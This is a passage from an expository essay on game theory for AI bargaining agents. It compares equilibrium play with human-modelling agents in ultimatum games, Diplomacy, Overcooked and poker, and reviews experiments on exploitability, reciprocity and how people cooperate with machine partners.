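A payoff maximizer that knows these acceptance rates offers 4 and earns 5.4 on average. The equilibrium player offers 1 and earns 0.9, a sixth as much. Raising the offer from 3 to 4 increases the proposer's average earnings because it cuts her share by a seventh but raises acceptance by half. Going from 4 to 5 lowers her earnings because it cuts her share by a sixth and raises acceptance by only a ninth.

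The same gap appears in the centipede game, where there is no insulting offer to refuse. Two players take turns, and each can either take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. Suppose Ann can take 4 on the first turn and leave Bob 1. If she passes, Bob can take 8 and leave her 2. If he passes too, Ann can take 16 and leave him 4, or pass a last time, which gives Bob 32 and her 8. By backward induction, Ann would take the 16 on her last turn, so Bob should take the 8 on his turn, so Ann should take the 4 on the first turn.

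In experiments, relatively few people take the pot on the first turn, and players end up with more than they would in equilibrium. If Bob passes with probability p, Ann's expected payoff from passing now and taking later is 2(1 − p) + 16p = 2 + 14p, which is more than the 4 she gets by taking now whenever p is above 1/7. So even a selfish player should pass if she thinks there is a modest chance that her partner will pass too.

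### Equilibrium agents at the negotiating table

Bargaining agents had this problem long before language models did. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys the negotiating programs that Kraus and her colleagues built. An early one negotiated a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain in which either side could walk out. When it followed a subgame perfect equilibrium, it never compromised, because the equilibrium agreement stayed the same throughout the negotiation. The people negotiating with it became frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal. The researchers then let the agent start from a different opening offer, concede some points and try to anticipate walkouts. This version scored higher than people in both roles, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

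For two later scenarios, a tobacco treaty and a job offer, the researchers computed an equilibrium strategy but never tested it against people. Its offers were much worse for the other side than the deals people normally reached, so the researchers expected people to reject them. They eventually built KBagent, which uses a small database of other people's past negotiations to estimate which offers a new partner is likely to accept. KBagent earned significantly more than people in both roles.

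The pattern repeated in Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade the resources they need to reach a goal. In one version, players could reveal private information before bargaining. The equilibrium agent scored lower than people. Its first-round offers were so generous that it gained little when people accepted them, and its last-round offers were so selfish that people mostly rejected them. SIGAL, an agent that learned from data how people make and answer offers, outscored both people and the equilibrium agent.

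In another version, agreements weren't binding and the subgame perfect strategy was to break them. In preliminary tests, an agent that played this way usually failed to reach its goal. The researchers then built PAL, which predicts how people will respond to offers and to what extent they will keep their agreements. PAL outscored people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel.

Equilibrium play did succeed in some settings. In a game where two sellers competed for one customer, an agent playing the customer's equilibrium strategy earned significantly more than people in that role in the United States, Israel and China. It asked for more than human customers did, and the sellers agreed. Kraus attributes this to competition between the sellers, which seems plausible because a seller who turns down a demanding customer may lose the contract to the other seller.

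The equilibrium agent did worse than people as a seller, probably because it assumed that customers would always reach their goal when they could, and some human customers didn't. The researchers estimated how often this happened in each country, gave the agent those estimates and made it more averse to risk. It then outscored human sellers in all three countries.

In a field experiment on the Los Angeles metro, game-theoretic schedules for fare inspections also did better than random schedules that officers could adjust using their knowledge of the current situation. Inspectors and fare dodgers have nearly opposite interests, so their game is close to zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does.

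Kraus suggests that equilibrium strategies do better in security games because the person makes only one choice, whereas a negotiator makes many. But an ultimatum responder also makes only one choice, and equilibrium offers do badly there. Whether the person can hurt the agent by refusing to cooperate may matter more than the number of choices. Even in security games, defenders in lab experiments did better when their strategy allowed for attackers' limited rationality.

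### When there is more than one equilibrium

An agent can also fail when its partner plays a different equilibrium. When two people walk toward each other in a corridor, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to keep left, and another for both to keep right. But an agent that keeps left will bump into everyone who keeps right, and it can't work out which side people use by thinking harder about the corridor.

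Self-play, which trains a program against copies of itself, produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In a cooperative game, though, the copies can settle on habits that work only among themselves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Agents that invent their own way of communicating will almost certainly not invent English, however much computing power they have.

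Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and players usually need temporary allies to make progress. Two allies might both benefit from an attack, but it works only if they agree on whose unit attacks and whose supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves alone.

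In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train a Diplomacy agent called DORA without human data. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for the current position and chooses its move from it. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78 percent of the points against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

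The seven-player results were very different. The researchers put one agent into games with six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3 percent. SearchBot, an earlier agent, also searches for an equilibrium on each turn but starts from a model of human play.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
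| DORA, original run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, original run | 3.2% |

A lone DORA did poorly against six SearchBots, and so did a lone SearchBot against six copies of DORA, which suggests that neither agent is simply stronger. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting point couldn't play well together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably reaches different equilibria from different starting points. They can't be sure, because the method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with seven players.

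Another agent used much the same training method but started from human games. It scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots but only 3.2 percent against six DORAs. So learning from people helped it against opponents that also played somewhat like people, but not against opponents that played differently.

### Sharing a kitchen with a person

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. Both receive the same reward, so their interests don't conflict, and the experiment isolates the value of knowing how people play.

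The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained an agent by trial and error to earn as much as possible with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a varied population of agents.

Sixty people then played online, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than either of the others. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the remaining two.

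The self-play agents' failures look a lot like the corridor problem. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if traffic should flow in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and sometimes stood waiting at it while the person filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the imitation model as an agent, pairing it with a second imitation model trained on separate human games. The first model did at least as well as the self-play agents but worse than the agent trained to respond to people.

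Training with a human model helped less with real people than with simulated ones, perhaps because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. A bad model of people could also do harm. One planning agent got stuck in loops when its partner didn't behave as the model predicted.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tried to prepare an agent for a wider range of partners by training it on many ways of coordinating, then tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score above 3.25, the average that people achieve with an expert human partner. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

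Variety of this kind may not be enough, because people can have goals that the score doesn't capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who only wants to cook with tomatoes. An agent that had practiced with varied partners that all maximized the score ignored this preference, added onions and produced worthless soup. *CooT* (2025), which also includes an Overcooked study with human participants, presents an agent meant to learn during play how to coordinate with its partner.

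### Keeping the search close to human play

If self-play drifts away from human habits and imitation copies human mistakes, an obvious compromise is to search for good moves while penalizing departures from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. Let τ be a model of how people play and π the agent's own strategy. The agent maximizes

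u(π) − λ·D(π‖τ),

where u is its expected payoff and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities in π depart from those in τ. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If each action a has a fixed value Q(a), the best strategy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people attack 20 percent of the time and hold their position otherwise, and attacking is worth 1 point more than holding. With λ = 10 the agent attacks 22 percent of the time, with λ = 1 it attacks 40 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.1 it almost always attacks. If τ gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to the logit response from the first section, with precision 1/λ. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero however good it looks, which protects human conventions but also rules out new moves.

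Jacob and colleagues tested the method in no-press Diplomacy, in a pool of eight agents. An agent with a small λ scored 32.9 percent, a similar agent with no penalty scored 31.3 percent, and pure imitation scored 7.9 percent. Search clearly beat imitation, but the gap between the two search agents could be due to chance. None of the opponents were people.

Bakhtin and colleagues changed piKL for their agent Diplodocus, which assumes that players vary in how closely they stick to human habits, with λ anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. But after the opening turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it is nearly free to maximize its payoff. This makes it much closer to a payoff maximizer with a good model of people than to a human imitator.

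A 2022 tournament had 62 human players and 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ. The other two were DORA and BRBot, which approximates a best response to the imitation model. Each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Average score against people | Standard error |
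|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. But the errors are large, and the researchers caution that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is less likely to be due to chance.

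Diplodocus also scored higher than BRBot in games against other programs (28 to 29 percent, compared with 18), which makes its lead in the tournament more credible. BRBot probably did worse because it is a best response to an imitation model that blunders more than people do, so it relies on mistakes that real opponents don't make.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its agent, Cicero, infers other players' intentions from their messages and writes messages that serve its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) combined the same methods, training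 a best response to human players of varying skill while keeping it close to human conventions.

Each of these agents was trained for a particular game, and they predate the language models that now bargain for people. More recently, *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) pairs payoff-maximizing AI agents with simulated humans who weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The simulations can suggest where human biases might help or hurt, but the paper doesn't present them as predictions of how people and AI agents will behave.

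### Knowing people without being fair

A defender of selfish agents can accept nearly all of this evidence, because it favors agents that know how people play, and such agents need not be fair. In the ultimatum example, the payoff maximizer offers 4 only because people so often refuse less. If 90 percent of people accepted 1, it would offer 1. The Overcooked results don't support fairness either, since the two cooks had nothing to divide.

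An agent that uses knowledge of people can leave them worse off. Kraus's NegoChat extended KBagent to negotiate by chat, where people like to settle one issue at a time. NegoChat reached significantly better deals for itself than KBagent did, and in less time. But people did worse on average against NegoChat than against KBagent, and the two sides' combined score was not significantly higher. Kraus doesn't count this as a fault, because the goal was to maximize the agent's own score.

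I would put the case for fairness more modestly: as a rule of thumb, it can be cheap.

 

With the acceptance rates above, an agent that always offers 5 earns 5.0, only 7 percent less than the payoff maximizer. A human imitator that offers 3, 4 and 5 equally often earns about 4.9. Both strategies earn more than five times as much as the equilibrium player, and neither requires knowing the acceptance rates.

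The even split is also safer if the agent's model of people is wrong. An offer of 4 leaves the agent 6, so it beats an offer of 5 only if more than 83 percent of people accept it (5.0/6). A payoff maximizer that expects 90 percent acceptance and gets 75 percent earns 4.5, less than the even split would have earned. Such errors are likely with unfamiliar partners. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that methods for modeling an opponent often rest on restrictive assumptions and require some prior knowledge of that opponent. Kraus's team built NegoChat on data from Israel and Egypt and had to spend a lot of time and effort adapting it to a new setting.

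But making a fair offer costs the agent little money here only because the responder can refuse. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, an agent that gives away half earns half as much as one that keeps everything.

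## Is a fair agent easier to exploit?

Partners can learn how an agent plays and plan around it. A firm that uses one negotiating program thousands of times gives the other side thousands of chances to learn the worst terms the program will accept. Defenders of equilibrium play therefore worry less about what an agent earns against the average person than about what it loses to someone who has studied it.

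### The guarantee in zero-sum games

The case for equilibrium play is strong in two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages zero against every opponent, even one who knows her strategy in full.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this type has such a strategy. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when she plays x and her opponent plays y. Then

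max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the middle is the least the opponent can hold her to. Their common value v is the value of the game, and if she follows an equilibrium strategy, she never averages less than v.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game also have the same value, and one player's strategy from any equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from any other. So two agents can't miscoordinate by choosing different equilibria, the way separately trained copies of DORA apparently did in seven-player Diplomacy.

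Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ₁ as

ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of (v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)),

which is the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against the opponent who hurts it most. Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero. A strategy is ε-safe if no opponent can push it more than ε below the value.

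Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so he gains 0.25 points per round on average. This gain is the first player's exploitability.

An equilibrium player can't take advantage of the rock-lover, though, because it averages zero against every opponent. An agent that always plays paper would earn 0.25 against the rock-lover, but its own exploitability is 1, because the opponent can switch to scissors.

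### Profiting from weak opponents at limited risk

An agent can also choose a strategy in between, such as one that risks losing at most 0.1 points per round on average. It can keep playing rock a third of the time, raise paper to 43.3 percent and lower scissors to 23.3 percent. Against the rock-lover, paper earns 0.25 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so the agent makes 0.25 × (0.433 − 0.233) = 0.05. It loses the full 0.1 only to an opponent who never plays rock, such as one who always plays paper or always plays scissors.

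An ε-safe best response is the most profitable strategy among those that risk no more than ε. McCracken and Bowling proposed the idea in 2004. Johanson and colleagues wrote that it was too hard to compute for even moderately large games, and that nobody had used it in anything bigger than rock-paper-scissors.

The 2007 paper introduced the restricted Nash response, a method that works for much larger games. The agent has a model of its opponent, but the model may be inaccurate. The agent therefore solves for the equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play whatever hurts the agent most. With p = 0 it gets the ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it gets a best response to the model.

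In the rock-paper-scissors example, the shift toward paper earns 0.05 if the model is right and loses 0.1 in the worst case. If p is the probability that the model is right, the shift is worth making only when 0.05p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), which means p must be above two-thirds. Below that, the agent sticks to equilibrium play. Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response for some ε, so no other strategy with the same worst case does better against the model.

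They tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. One opponent, a program called A60, was very weak. The table gives average winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet, which is the bet size in the first two rounds. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other programs | Average against the other seven programs |
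|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 51 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −472 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 7 |

The best response won more than twenty times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, but it lost to all seven other programs. The best responses to the six other opponents all lost to A60, even though A60 was weak. The restricted response gave up most of the profit from A60 but lost very little to the other programs. The near-equilibrium program did better than the restricted response against every opponent except A60, so a restricted response makes sense only for an agent that has some idea who its opponent is.

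An agent can also learn during play which response works against its opponent. Johanson and colleagues built a player that switches among four restricted responses depending on which is doing well. Over matches of 1,000 hands, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two programs it had no model of. A version that switched among plain best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

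However, the models behind the best responses typically came from 5 million observed hands, more than any person plays against one partner. An agent that negotiates with people would have to rely on data from other people, as Kraus's KBagent did, so it would have good reason to choose a lower p.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found that an agent can exploit an opponent without risk in games where the opponent can give gifts, which are mistakes that lose value even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total of the gifts it has received and never risks more than that total. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes an earlier conjecture that exploitation without risk was impossible.

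Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against equilibrium play. Suppose we add a fourth move that loses 1 point to every other move. An opponent who plays it once gives the agent a point. The agent can then play one round with an exploitability of up to 1 and still expect to at least break even. Poker has gifts too, which is how the near-equilibrium program won 93 per hand from A60 without trying to exploit it.

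Newer methods extend this approach. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a strategy with a known guarantee v_ref and permits only strategies x for which

W(x) ≥ v_ref − ρ,

where W(x) is the worst-case expected payoff and ρ is the amount the agent may risk. The limit also covers moves that the agent makes only to learn about its opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes responses based on how often the opponent has made each move, and calculates the exact worst-case loss of each response before the agent uses it. That requires a game small enough for a computer to solve completely, which rules out open-ended negotiation.

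Even in zero-sum games, an agent can protect itself without always playing the equilibrium. It can start with the equilibrium strategy and deviate within a set limit as it learns.

### Why the guarantee is worth little in bargaining

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt an equilibrium player, because the equilibrium player gains whatever the opponent loses. In bargaining, both sides can lose, as when a responder refuses an equilibrium proposer's low offer.

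The guaranteed minimum in the ultimatum game is zero for both players, because the responder can refuse every offer and the proposer can offer nothing. If we measure exploitability against that minimum, a proposer who offers half and one who offers the smallest coin both have an exploitability of zero. The generous proposer may still give away more than she needed to, but that isn't a loss under this definition.

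A payoff maximizer is easier to exploit as the responder. If it plays only once, it accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this offers it 1 and keeps 9. An agent that refuses unfair offers is harder to exploit this way, provided the proposer knows it will refuse. A payoff maximizer can protect itself only if it expects refusing an offer to improve later ones.

A player in a social dilemma can guarantee itself a payoff, but only a low one. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 30 if they cooperate and 17 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 37 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 17, so an agent that maximizes only its guaranteed payoff will always defect. Two such agents get 17 each when they could have had 30.

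Researchers have adapted safe exploitation to games that aren't zero-sum. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets an agent set how much it trusts a prediction of its opponent's play and how much risk it will tolerate. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a generalization of the restricted Nash response that also covers games with several players. These methods can limit how much an agent loses by trusting the wrong partner. But limiting losses doesn't produce the gains from cooperation, which depend on what the partner expects the agent to do next.

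DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use a definition that fits these games better. They call an agent non-exploitable if its opponent has no incentive to hold it below some fair payoff. Their algorithm tries out strategies suited to different types of opponent, then switches to a policy that enforces a fair share if it detects evidence of exploitation.

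### Unconditional kindness and reciprocity

Whether exploiting a fair agent is worthwhile depends on how the agent reacts. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above continues after each round with probability 0.8. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses the same payoffs and probability in a laboratory experiment with people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so after the first round, players can expect four more.

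A partner who always defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 37 in every round, for an expected total of 185, while the cooperator gets nothing. Against a tit-for-tat agent, the defector gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each later round, because the agent copies his defection. His expected total is then 37 + 4 × 17 = 105, less than the 5 × 30 = 150 he would get by cooperating throughout.

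| Agent's strategy | Partner's total if he always defects | Partner's total if he always cooperates | Agent's total against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 185 | 150 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 105 | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 85 | 0 | 85 |

A partner who always defects earns 35 more than one who always cooperates if the agent is unconditionally kind, but 45 less if the agent reciprocates. Tit-for-tat is also hard to cheat in subtler ways. A partner who defects once and cooperates from then on earns 37, then 0 while the agent retaliates, then 30 per round. The expected total is 133, compared with 150 for always cooperating.

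Tit-for-tat still loses something by cooperating first, however. Against a constant defector it earns 4 × 17 = 68, which is 17 less than it would have earned by defecting from the start. No other opponent can push it below 68, so by the usual measure its exploitability over the whole game is 17, compared with 85 for the unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat takes this loss only once per partner, so in a game ten times as long it would still lose 17 to a constant defector, while the unconditional cooperator would lose ten times as much as before.

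An agent that doesn't know its partner has to weigh this cost against what it gains from partners who reciprocate. Suppose a share q of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat gains 150 − 105 = 45 over constant defection with each reciprocator and loses 17 with each defector. It does better when

45q > 17(1 − q),

or when q is above 17/62, about 27 percent. In such a population, a selfish agent that expects at least three partners in ten to reciprocate should therefore start out kindly. Partners who cooperate unconditionally would change the calculation, because an agent that always defects earns 185 from each of them and one that plays tit-for-tat earns only 150. So the more unconditionally kind agents there are, the better it pays to be a defector.

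Mistakes cause more trouble for tit-for-tat. If two agents both play it and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until the game ends or another mistake occurs. They then average 18.5 points per round instead of 30.

A more forgiving agent can break the cycle, but it is also easier to exploit. Suppose it overlooks each defection with probability g. A constant defector then earns 105 + 80g, while the agent earns 68(1 − g). With g = 0.1, the defector gets 113, still well below the 150 from always cooperating, and the agent gets about 61. Always defecting beats always cooperating only when the agent forgives more than 56 percent of defections. So an agent can forgive some defections without making constant defection the better strategy, and it probably needs to wherever partners misread each other.

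All of these results depend on the game being likely enough to continue. For the payoffs here, the more general condition is a probability of at least 0.35. If two strangers meet only once, a reciprocal agent that must move first has no more protection than an unconditionally kind one.

### How people treat a kind machine they meet once

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on these single encounters. Online workers played either another person or an AI agent, and knew which. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so it was a human imitator in this report's terms.

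The clearest evidence comes from a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points for each side or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Of the people in the second role, 75 percent shared when they knew that another person had left them the decision, compared with 34 percent when they knew it was an AI.

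People didn't do this because they expected the machine to be selfish. Before finding out what the first player had done, 79 percent had predicted that a human partner would cooperate and 83 percent had predicted it of an AI. People also cooperated less with the AI in two games where both sides moved at the same time:

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
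| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

In chicken, defecting pays if the other player cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns the most by cooperating too, and defecting would only put her ahead of her partner. The difference in the stag hunt could be due to chance. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they should have defected more in the stag hunt as well, but they seem to have defected when it made them money.

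The researchers then designed a game in which the AI's trust was harder to attribute to self-interest. A person first chose whether to continue. The AI then chose whether to stop or to trust the person, who could split the points evenly or take them all. Stopping guaranteed the AI as many points as it would get from an even split. Among people who reached the final choice, 43 percent split evenly with a human partner and 22 percent with an AI. Each percentage is based on only about 50 choices, but the difference is in the same direction as in the trust game. People who took everything also reported feeling less guilty when the victim was an AI.

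In the trust game, the first player could take a safe 30 points or trust the second player, which earned 70 points if that player shared and nothing otherwise. Trusting was therefore the better choice on average only if the second player shared more than 43 percent of the time. When the first player was human, partners shared 75 percent of the time, so trusting earned about 53 points on average. The AI's partners shared only 34 percent of the time, so when it copied people and trusted, it averaged about 24 points. A payoff maximizer with good data on how people treat machines would have taken the 30 points.

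The answer varies by country, though. The 2021 participants were in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Among second players in Japan, 56 percent shared with an AI that had trusted them and 66 percent shared with a person, a difference that may be due to chance. An AI that trusted Japanese partners would have earned about 39 points on average, more than it would have earned by not trusting them. People who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 in Japan and at 0.7 in the United States.

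Both studies predate today's chatbots. The participants had only a short description of the AI and couldn't exchange messages with it. The stakes were also low, with 70 points worth $1.40 in the American experiments. Although the researchers told one group that the AI earned money for an institution, participants couldn't see a particular person losing out. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that people reciprocate substantially more when they know that a human receives the machine's payoff. An agent that clearly acts for someone may therefore fare better than the AI in these games did.

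Ophelia Deroy, senior author of the 2021 study, warned more broadly in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realize it will be "cooperative no matter what." Her warning fits the calculation for the unconditional cooperator, but it is a weaker argument against fairness, since a fair agent can stop cooperating with people who take advantage of it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated as much with fair agents as with other people, but less with agents built to cooperate consistently.

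### The advantage of being known to refuse

Fairness can even help an agent bargain. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to back down. Robert Frank applied a similar idea to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People hesitate to cheat someone who will clearly get angry and retaliate even at a loss, so they may treat a person better because of a temper that looks irrational.

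An AI agent could do the same for its principal. Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game to split 10 sends an agent that refuses anything below 4, and the proposer can see this rule. A proposer who cares only about money will offer 4, because she keeps 6 that way and would get nothing by offering 3. If the responder had sent a payoff maximizer, the proposer would have offered 1. The agent that is willing to lose money therefore earns four times as much, and it never has to refuse an offer.

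In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this agent has an α of 2, because 10 × 2/(1 + 2 × 2) = 4. But the argument also applies to greedy agents. One that visibly refuses anything below 9 would get 9 from the same proposer, so the best rule to commit to against selfish opponents is a greedy one. A moderate rule needs another justification, such as that some proposers would rather have no deal than an insulting one.

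The commitment also fails if the proposer can't see it. Suppose a proposer knows only that a share q of responders' agents refuse offers below 4, while the rest accept 1. Offering 4 earns her 6 for certain, and offering 1 earns her 9(1 − q) on average, so she offers 4 if q is above one-third.

- If fewer than a third of agents refuse, she offers 1. The refusing agents get nothing and the others get 1.
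- If more than a third refuse, she offers 4 to everyone. The refusing agents get 4, and so do the ones that would have accepted 1.

In both cases, a principal gains nothing by sending an agent that refuses low offers. He gains only from the refusals of other people's agents, so he can free-ride on them. If proposers occasionally make a low offer by mistake, agents that refuse it do slightly worse than agents that accept it, so principals have a reason to switch to agents that accept. Once enough principals switch, offers fall back to 1.

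Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a more general result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, players act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. When players can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn everyone more if they all played it. When preferences are hidden, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Preferences that differ from the material payoffs can still survive, but they no longer move the population away from equilibrium.

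*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) studies hired delegates whose contracts the other side can't see. AI agents raise the same problem, because a principal can announce that his agent refuses low offers and then instruct it to accept them. Frank's angry negotiator is believable partly because rage is hard to fake, but a language model can easily write a furious message. To make the refusal rule credible, a principal would need something like a long public record of refusals or an outside party that verifies what the agent is running. He would also have to be unable to overrule the agent, or the proposer could go directly to him with an offer of 1.

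Fixed rules can fail when both sides use them, even if each side can see the other's rule. If the responder's agent refuses any offer below 4 and the proposer's agent never offers more than 3, the agents make no deal and both principals get nothing.

How often this happens depends on how greedy the rules are. Suppose two principals are splitting 10, and each chooses between a flexible agent and one that insists on an amount d above 5. Two flexible agents split evenly. A flexible agent gives way to an unyielding one and gets 10 − d. Two unyielding agents get nothing. Let h be the probability that the other principal sends an unyielding agent. A flexible agent then earns (10 − d)h + 5(1 − h) on average and an unyielding one earns d(1 − h). In the equilibrium where both principals choose with the same probabilities, these amounts are equal, which gives

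h = (d − 5)/5.

If the unyielding agents insist on 6, each principal sends one 20 percent of the time. Talks break down in 4 percent of cases (0.2²), and each side earns 4.8 on average. If they insist on 9, each principal sends one 80 percent of the time. Talks then break down in 64 percent of cases, and each side earns only 1.8 on average. If both sent flexible agents, each would earn 5, but each would then be tempted to switch to an unyielding one.

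Fair refusal rules don't have this problem as long as both agents measure the shares in the same way. Two agents that each refuse less than 4 can agree on any split from 4–6 to 6–4. Two agents that follow Fehr and Schmidt's formula can always agree on an even split, since neither holds out for as much as 5. But if one agent thinks it did most of the work and deserves 7, and the other insists on at least 4, their demands add up to 11 and the talks fail, although both are trying to be fair.

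## How do people treat a machine partner?

Fair play benefits an agent only if people respond to it, and they may respond differently to a machine. People often cooperate less once they know their partner is a machine, a drop researchers call the machine penalty. Karpus and colleagues found it in single encounters without conversation, where Americans expected an AI to cooperate and took advantage of it anyway. Anwar and Georgalos cite Chugunova and Sele's (2022) review of 138 papers, which found that people facing machines reacted with less emotion, thought less about the other side's intentions, and cooperated less.

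But the drop in cooperation with machine partners varies widely across recent experiments, from more than 25 percentage points to no detectable difference. In one experiment, people cooperated slightly more with the machine.

### The label and the behavior

People can cooperate less with a machine for two reasons. They may react to the word "machine", or the machine may play differently from a person. Write C(label, play) for the share of people who cooperate, where the label is what the researchers say about the partner and the play is how the partner really behaves. Strictly speaking, the machine penalty is

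C(human label, b) − C(machine label, b),

with the same behavior b in both terms. Many experiments instead compare people who play people with people who play an AI agent. That difference has two parts:

C(human label, human play) − C(machine label, AI play)
= [C(human label, human play) − C(machine label, human play)]
+ [C(machine label, human play) − C(machine label, AI play)].

The first bracket is the penalty, and the second is the effect of the AI's own play. If the label lowers cooperation with the AI by 15 points, but seeing it play nicely raises cooperation by 20, people in the experiment will cooperate 5 points more with the machine despite the penalty.

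Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of what a partner is from the effect of what people are told it is. As Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe the study in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. A principal who cares only about results would therefore prefer to hide that his agent is a bot.

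*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 3,552 online participants played several two-player games and ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision. When it did, participants were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and they coordinated less well.

Players in a pure coordination game gain nothing by exploiting each other. They only have to guess what the other side will do. The drop in coordination may therefore mean that people were less sure what ChatGPT would choose, as well as less inclined to be kind to it.

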